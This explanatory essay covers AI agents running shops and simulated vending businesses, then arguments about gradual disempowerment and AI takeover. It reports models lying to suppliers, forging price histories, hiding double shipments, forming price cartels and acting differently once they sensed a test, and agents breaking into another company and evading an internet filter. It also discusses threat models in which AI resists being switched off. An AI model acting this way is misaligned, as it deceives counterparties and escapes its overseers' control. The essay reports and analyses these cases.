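Adding an AI manager helped much less. This second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Unsurprisingly, Seymour had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius, since both ran on the same model.

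Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the rules around the same time, the shop's accounts can't show how much each change contributed. Customers' behavior also changed, as employees got bored with haggling and tried other tricks. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People had to step in both times, and they still approved every purchase and stocked the shelves.

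The improvement soon proved fragile with new customers. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the setups from both phases in their newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters got the agent to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

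### The same test with better models

A simulation can change the model while keeping everything else the same, which wasn't possible in the shop. In late 2025 Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of its test that lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts. The models still start with $500 and pay $2 a day, so a model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. They also have better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version, so scores from the two can't be compared directly.

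In the new version, though, every model gets the same money, tools and instructions, and the results differ widely. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average scores for four successive models from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, Grok 4.5 with $3,887, Grok 4.6 with $9,047 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score as of September 2026, $15,515. A better model is therefore enough to turn a loss into a large profit, at least in a simulation. The best agents keep working at the same rate all year and buy cheaply, either by haggling or by finding better suppliers.

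People could probably still do much better. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's score. This figure does not come from an actual run.

A final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out in a review of half a dozen similar tests. Newer models from the same company don't always earn more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5's $11,182. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes why Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. The model realised that it was taking a test and recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity and a reference price. It may have known more than most models about how the simulation worked, but it was too suspicious to make full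 use of that knowledge. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly.

### Profits nobody explained how to make

The profitable models are far harder to exploit than Claudius was. Some of them now refuse most refunds and lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote it, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the figure up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged the lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice. Opus 5, which set a record for the test at the time, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models.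 TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

Lying isn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the models that lied, and Andon Labs never caught it in a lie. But these episodes suggest that the newer models pursue the goal in their instructions more single-mindedly. Opus 5.5 forged a price history to lower its costs, though nobody had told it to.

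### A shop with a lease

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, chose the stock, hired painters and recruited two employees. Andon Labs's founders never expected the shop to make much money.

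Luna was still bad at keeping track of things. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to call in an employee at the last minute (SFist, *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026). In August it fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone had to remind it of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting (bzh.life, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*). Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent accounts for roughly half of that. A visitor from SFGate found no customers in September, and the shop was still losing money.

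Many new boutiques with human managers also lose money, so the forgotten rota is better evidence of how well Luna manages than the losses are. A café in Stockholm run by another of Andon Labs' agents apparently did good business in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But customers may have come for the novelty, and two weeks of good sales don't show that a café is profitable.

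Luna also has less authority over its staff than it appears to. Andon Labs legally employs the workers, guarantees their wages, and says it will step in when needed. The company also helped with the lease and permits. Luna can dismiss workers only because the company allows it, and the company could end the experiment by cancelling a credit card.

### What the money bought

The early results rule out the simplest version of the blogger's claim. Claudius and the first models on Vending-Bench had money, useful tools and a clear instruction to make a profit, but many of them lost the money. A fivefold increase in starting money barely helped.

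The blogger could reply that the resources that matter are those used to train a model, not the $500 in a vending machine account. This is a stronger position, because developers kept spending on better models and the better models became profitable. But the spending also made the models less like the primitive learner in the blogger's argument. To do well on Vending-Bench 2, a model has to notice when a supplier is cheating, find another when one closes, and work out what to offer a supplier it has never dealt with. These tasks involve a goal and at least some reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

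Still, the early failures don't prove that running a business requires reasoning. Ordinary stock-control software tracks deliveries without understanding them, and a rule against selling below cost would have prevented most of the losses on tungsten cubes. Anthropic's shop improved partly because people added tools and rules like these. A much simpler program might run a vending machine profitably if people wrote enough good procedures for it. The foresight would then come from those people, much as the chess network that played without search got its foresight from Stockfish.

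## Economies that hand decisions to AI under competition

Andon Labs can close Luna's shop by cancelling a credit card. That is easy because one small company owns the experiment and hardly anyone relies on it. If most firms in a country ran on agents like Luna, every owner could still cancel a card, but the first to do so would lose customers to the others. The strongest version of the blogger's claim uses this difference to argue that people could lose lasting control of their society even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

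### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work, pay taxes and fill the army. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

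In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Firms grow, ship and brew coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI does the work instead, money will no longer go mainly to workers, and firms will cater to whoever has it.

Governments, similarly, built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both limits. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on revenue from sources such as oil, tax their citizens little, and so have less reason to listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens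 the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. An idea that ruins the people who hold it has usually died out with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy people to pass it on.

The rentier states are the best evidence for this part of the argument because they are real places where the government needs its people less. They don't show that every government would behave like that. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is, although it also taxes its citizens heavily. Institutions built while a government needed its people may outlast that need, at least for a while.

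### Why holding back is expensive

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will put firms and governments at a disadvantage if they keep people in charge. A firm that insists on human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officers and planners will fear falling behind its rivals.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of personal opinions, illustrates this with two investment firms that use equally good AI to pick trades. One has a team study each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more.

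The example leaves out what happens when the AI is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each trade earns $10. The careful firm makes 100 trades a day and the blind one makes 1,000, so the blind firm earns an extra $9,000 a day. One trade in 100,000 is a disaster that a reviewer would have prevented, so the blind firm has one every 100 days. By then it has earned an extra $900,000. If the disaster costs $5 million and the firm has to pay all of it, the careful firm ends up with more money. If other people bear 90% of the cost, the blind firm loses only $500,000 and ends up with more.

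Competition therefore favours the firm with the least oversight only when review costs more than the firm itself loses from mistakes. A law that makes firms pay for the damage they cause can change the result. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that firms also influence the law, and that those that grow rich from AI will have more money to spend on lobbying.

They also think the obvious remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy coffee again, but they now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. They can keep buying what they need only as long as the government keeps paying them.

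In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion about competition. They argue that each firm might prefer to leave some decisions to people, but will have to hand them to AI because its rivals do. They expect the change to be permanent because AI's abilities are growing much faster than people's. Their argument concerns AI that can do every economically valuable task better than a person, which would be far more capable than agents like Luna. They also expect such AI to seek power of its own accord, so competition is only part of their argument.

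Workers might get little warning that AI will replace them, because rising wages don't guarantee that their jobs are secure. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. A person can now finish ten reports in the time that one used to take, and can charge more per hour as long as nobody else can do the last step. Once AI can do that step too, nobody needs to pay the person for it.

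### When less influence becomes no control

People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose they direct 90% of an economy's output, the economy then grows tenfold, and their share falls to 20%. They would direct more than twice as much output as before, but the other 80% would serve purposes they didn't choose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities. Like cattle on an industrial farm, people would then depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

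Relative disempowerment falls short of lasting control, because people might still vote to take the 8 units back. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what people intend, gave two reasons why such a reversal might fail. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose undoing it.

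His second answer reintroduces an AI system that seeks control, which the argument was supposed to do without. An AI workforce that stops people from dismissing it is resisting them. Automated armies raise the same difficulty. If an army keeps most people from recovering their share because a few owners or generals order it to, those few people still have control. If it does so without such orders, an AI system is holding on to power. This is the weakest step in the claim that people could permanently lose control without any AI system seeking it.

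Christiano's first answer, that people would have no alternative, avoids this difficulty. The MIRI essay makes the same point with a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI and then saves 200. Anyone who then proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more patients die each week. The essay also gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

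But people have long depended on electricity without losing control to the power grid. The hospital keeps its AI because the AI saves patients. Dependence becomes a loss of control only if the system stops serving people and they still can't replace it. To explain how that could happen, MIRI's essay assumes a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task. This AI has acquired its own goals and uses the position people gave it to pursue them. The essay is a good argument that such an AI wouldn't need to seize power stations and banks by force, but it doesn't support the blogger's claim, which is about a primitive AI.

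### Earlier versions

Before the interview, Christiano had described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the essay's first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and society gradually goes wrong because much of what they want is hard to measure. Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement are a small example. In the second part, training produces "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence until they dominate a system's behaviour and cause it to break down suddenly. Only the first part clearly involves nothing that seeks influence. The second resembles Hendrycks's argument that selection favours such patterns because they spread.

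In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, but no single person or machine is the cause. He calls a process, such as a war or an economy, robust and agent-agnostic if it doesn't depend much on who carries out which part of it. If one firm refuses to automate, another takes its customers and the process continues. In his stories, automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, in a "production web" that eventually needs nothing from outside.

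A good objection to the production web is that the story doesn't explain when a company would start using its resources against its owners. Every company in the web has owners. If a company's AI does what they want, the company can be fully automated, trade with the rest of the web and work as efficiently as any rival, and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who spend them on human things.

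This scenario requires another problem besides competition. The owners might be unable to tell whether their AI is serving them, which is how the greedy machines in Ely and Szentes's model take over. Or the AI might serve its owners well at everyone else's expense, as a polluting factory does. Competition makes either problem worse but doesn't create it by itself, so better monitoring could help with the first, and laws against harming third parties could help with the second.

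Competition can also favour AI that does its job badly. In one work of near-future fiction, a company replaces nearly all its architects with a chatbot. A property developer who hires the company gets cheap plans and a bigger profit. The flats have mould, rooms too narrow to use and enormous cooling bills, but tenants stay because housing is scarce. Other industries follow, leaving fewer and fewer experts to notice or repair the mistakes.

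This scenario could happen with less advanced technology than any of the others, and even if the AI were well-meaning. The AI in it is closer to the blogger's primitive learner than a superintelligence is. But customers, voters and courts would all have to put up with failing buildings, hospitals and power supplies for years, and even the story's author considers the scenario very unlikely. The part about the tenants is believable, because the person who chose the AI doesn't have to live with the results.

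### Whether a takeover needs planners

The best-known opposing view is that AI can take lasting control only if it plans to. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans using a model of the world. These systems also have *strategic awareness*, meaning their model covers what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. Such a system could predict the consequences of being turned off roughly as well as a person could. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

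Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because other accidents are passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or resist removal. An AI that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but no more than its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people decide to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. In 2021 he put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to over 10%. The estimate doesn't include gradual disempowerment without power-seeking.

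Carlsmith's reply only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues. He is right that a system without aims won't fight back, but other people may fight to keep it, as petrol stations might for pricing software that raises their margins. His point that such a system is limited to the power it already has doesn't help much either, since in the gradual scenario people keep giving the systems more. His reply is much stronger against the claim that the loss would be permanent. If no AI resists, people who agree to take decisions back can do so, however disruptive that is. Coordinating this would be extremely hard, but people have occasionally solved such problems.

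Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI may become far better than people in many fields but doubt that it will end up in charge. They distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge to a specification, from AI with long-term goals, such as steering a company for a decade. They argue that to take control, AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who are helped by short-term AI, which would give them excellent engineers, analysts and security software. They don't expect that to happen.

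One of their reasons is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple rule of thumb a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks further ahead, and they expect the same in business and politics. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which men who later ran large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors scored 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. They reason that companies would hire executives from the very top of the range if quick thinking were the key to leadership. This evidence is suggestive, but a future AI might differ from all of these men far more than they differ from one another.

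Another reason comes from reinforcement learning. If each step of a task has a probability q of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward after H steps is

(1 − q)ᴴ

With a 1% risk of failure at each step, a learner completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so on the longer task it rarely receives any reward to learn from. A company that has ruined its reputation also can't go back to an earlier point and try again, as a game program can.

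Barak and Edelman used GPT-3 as their example of a language model. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, as rising profits on Vending-Bench 2 show. Even the best agents still earned far less than Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that people keep an advantage over long time horizons.

Barak and Edelman's argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues can both be right. Barak and Edelman would class the day trading in the MIRI essay as a short-term task and expect AI to do it, but they would deny that a firm with a human chief executive must lose to one without. If so, competition would lead firms to hand trading decisions to AI while people kept the executive ones. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the executive would then have less real control, because someone who relies on AI for every fact and forecast may do little more than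 approve its advice.

Some AI researchers reply to all such reassurance that systems without goals can exist but won't matter. A robot could keep a house tidy by following thousands of fixed rules, such as taking empty cups to the kitchen, without ever looking for a better way to do it. These researchers expect systems that do look for better ways to overtake it eventually. Simple systems such as feed rankers and pricing programs have already changed what people read and probably what drivers pay for petrol, which is a reason to doubt the claim. But the claim is about who controls the future, and these systems haven't decided that.

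Carlsmith lists reasons to expect few planners in an automated economy. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and firms may avoid planners because of the risk. But he also thinks planning is useful enough for developers to want it, and the results from the simulated vending machines support this. Competition might therefore lead developers to build planners even if an automated economy could work without them, and by then people would already be used to leaving decisions to AI.

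### The comparison with corporations

Critics of the argument about planners have rewritten it with corporations in place of AI. A corporation pursues profit, which isn't the same as human wellbeing. It can do things that no individual can, and it seeks power by lobbying and buying rivals. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken control from people long ago. They have caused plenty of harm, but people have more or less kept them in check. So either the argument is wrong or it depends on some difference between AI and corporations that its proponents should spell out.

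The obvious difference is that corporations consist of people. Employees disagree with one another, leak documents and refuse to do things they find repellent, so a company has trouble keeping a large conspiracy secret. Carlsmith says in a note that human abilities constrain corporations and human values guide them, in ways that wouldn't apply to a company without people.

Kulveit and colleagues can make this reply more convincingly than anyone else in the debate. Their central argument is that institutions have behaved tolerably because they run on people, and that AI is about to change that. If employees kept corporations in check, the good record of corporations is weak evidence of how they would behave without employees.

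Employees aren't the only check on a company, however. The attorneys general who made Meta change its feeds for teenagers needed courts, a legal system that could take the company's money, and voters who cared, but they didn't need Meta's staff to rebel. An automated company would still be subject to all of these checks unless AI had weakened them as well. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues therefore requires the economy, culture and the state to go wrong together, which is much harder to establish than a claim about any one of them.

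### How much work firms have handed over

The argument relies on two claims that people can already check: that firms are handing their work to AI, and that competition stops any of them from holding back. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take until early 2031 for half of all firms to use AI. The survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, so it is a poor measure of how much of the economy is involved.

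McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If companies with AI were already far outcompeting those without it, one would expect more adopters to report higher profits. Competition may be forcing firms to pass the gains on to customers, in which case a firm might need AI just to maintain its profits. The survey can't distinguish this from AI not being much use yet.

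Programmers took up AI early, so software is a good place to look for its effects on output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). This gap would make sense if people still do the slow steps, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. Employers will need people for as long as those steps require them.

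The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar, because they expect firms to stop investing in human skills once automation seems likely, which later leaves fewer skilled people to choose from. But the study's title also reports no widespread displacement, and a gap of this kind can have other causes.

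Using AI is also different from letting it make decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which is more relevant to their argument than the number of firms using AI. The closest figure comes from the AI company Anthropic, which said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI, people still had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026).

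The companies that compete hardest over AI seem to be handing work to it faster than anyone else. That fits the argument, but these companies also know the technology best and have the most to gain from showing that it works.

### Whether AI companies can hold back

Anthropic is the clearest example of competition weakening restraint. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same reasoning. A company that isn't ahead has little reason to stop, because others will carry on.

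Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also got into real organisations' systems during tests, suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

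OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By the 25th, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

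OpenAI's rivals didn't wait, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Yet investors don't seem to have punished OpenAI immediately. On 29 September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. This is weak evidence because it concerns money OpenAI only hopes to raise, and a few days is too short to tell whether customers will leave.

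These pauses count against the blogger's prediction that nobody will restrain AI until it is too late. Companies stopped valuable work though no law required it. But the blogger also expected restraint once recklessness hurt AI's owners more than it helped them, which fits these cases quite well. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations. In the gradual scenario there may be no such incident, because each system does roughly what its owner asked. The pauses also mostly affected models still in development. A firm that has already rebuilt its business around AI would find it much harder to stop.

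The companies themselves seem to doubt that they can hold back alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

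On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, September 2026, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*), so a company that breaks it to get ahead of the others would face no legal penalty. Meta's settlement over teenagers' feeds was firmer, because it tied part of the payment to what Meta's rivals do.
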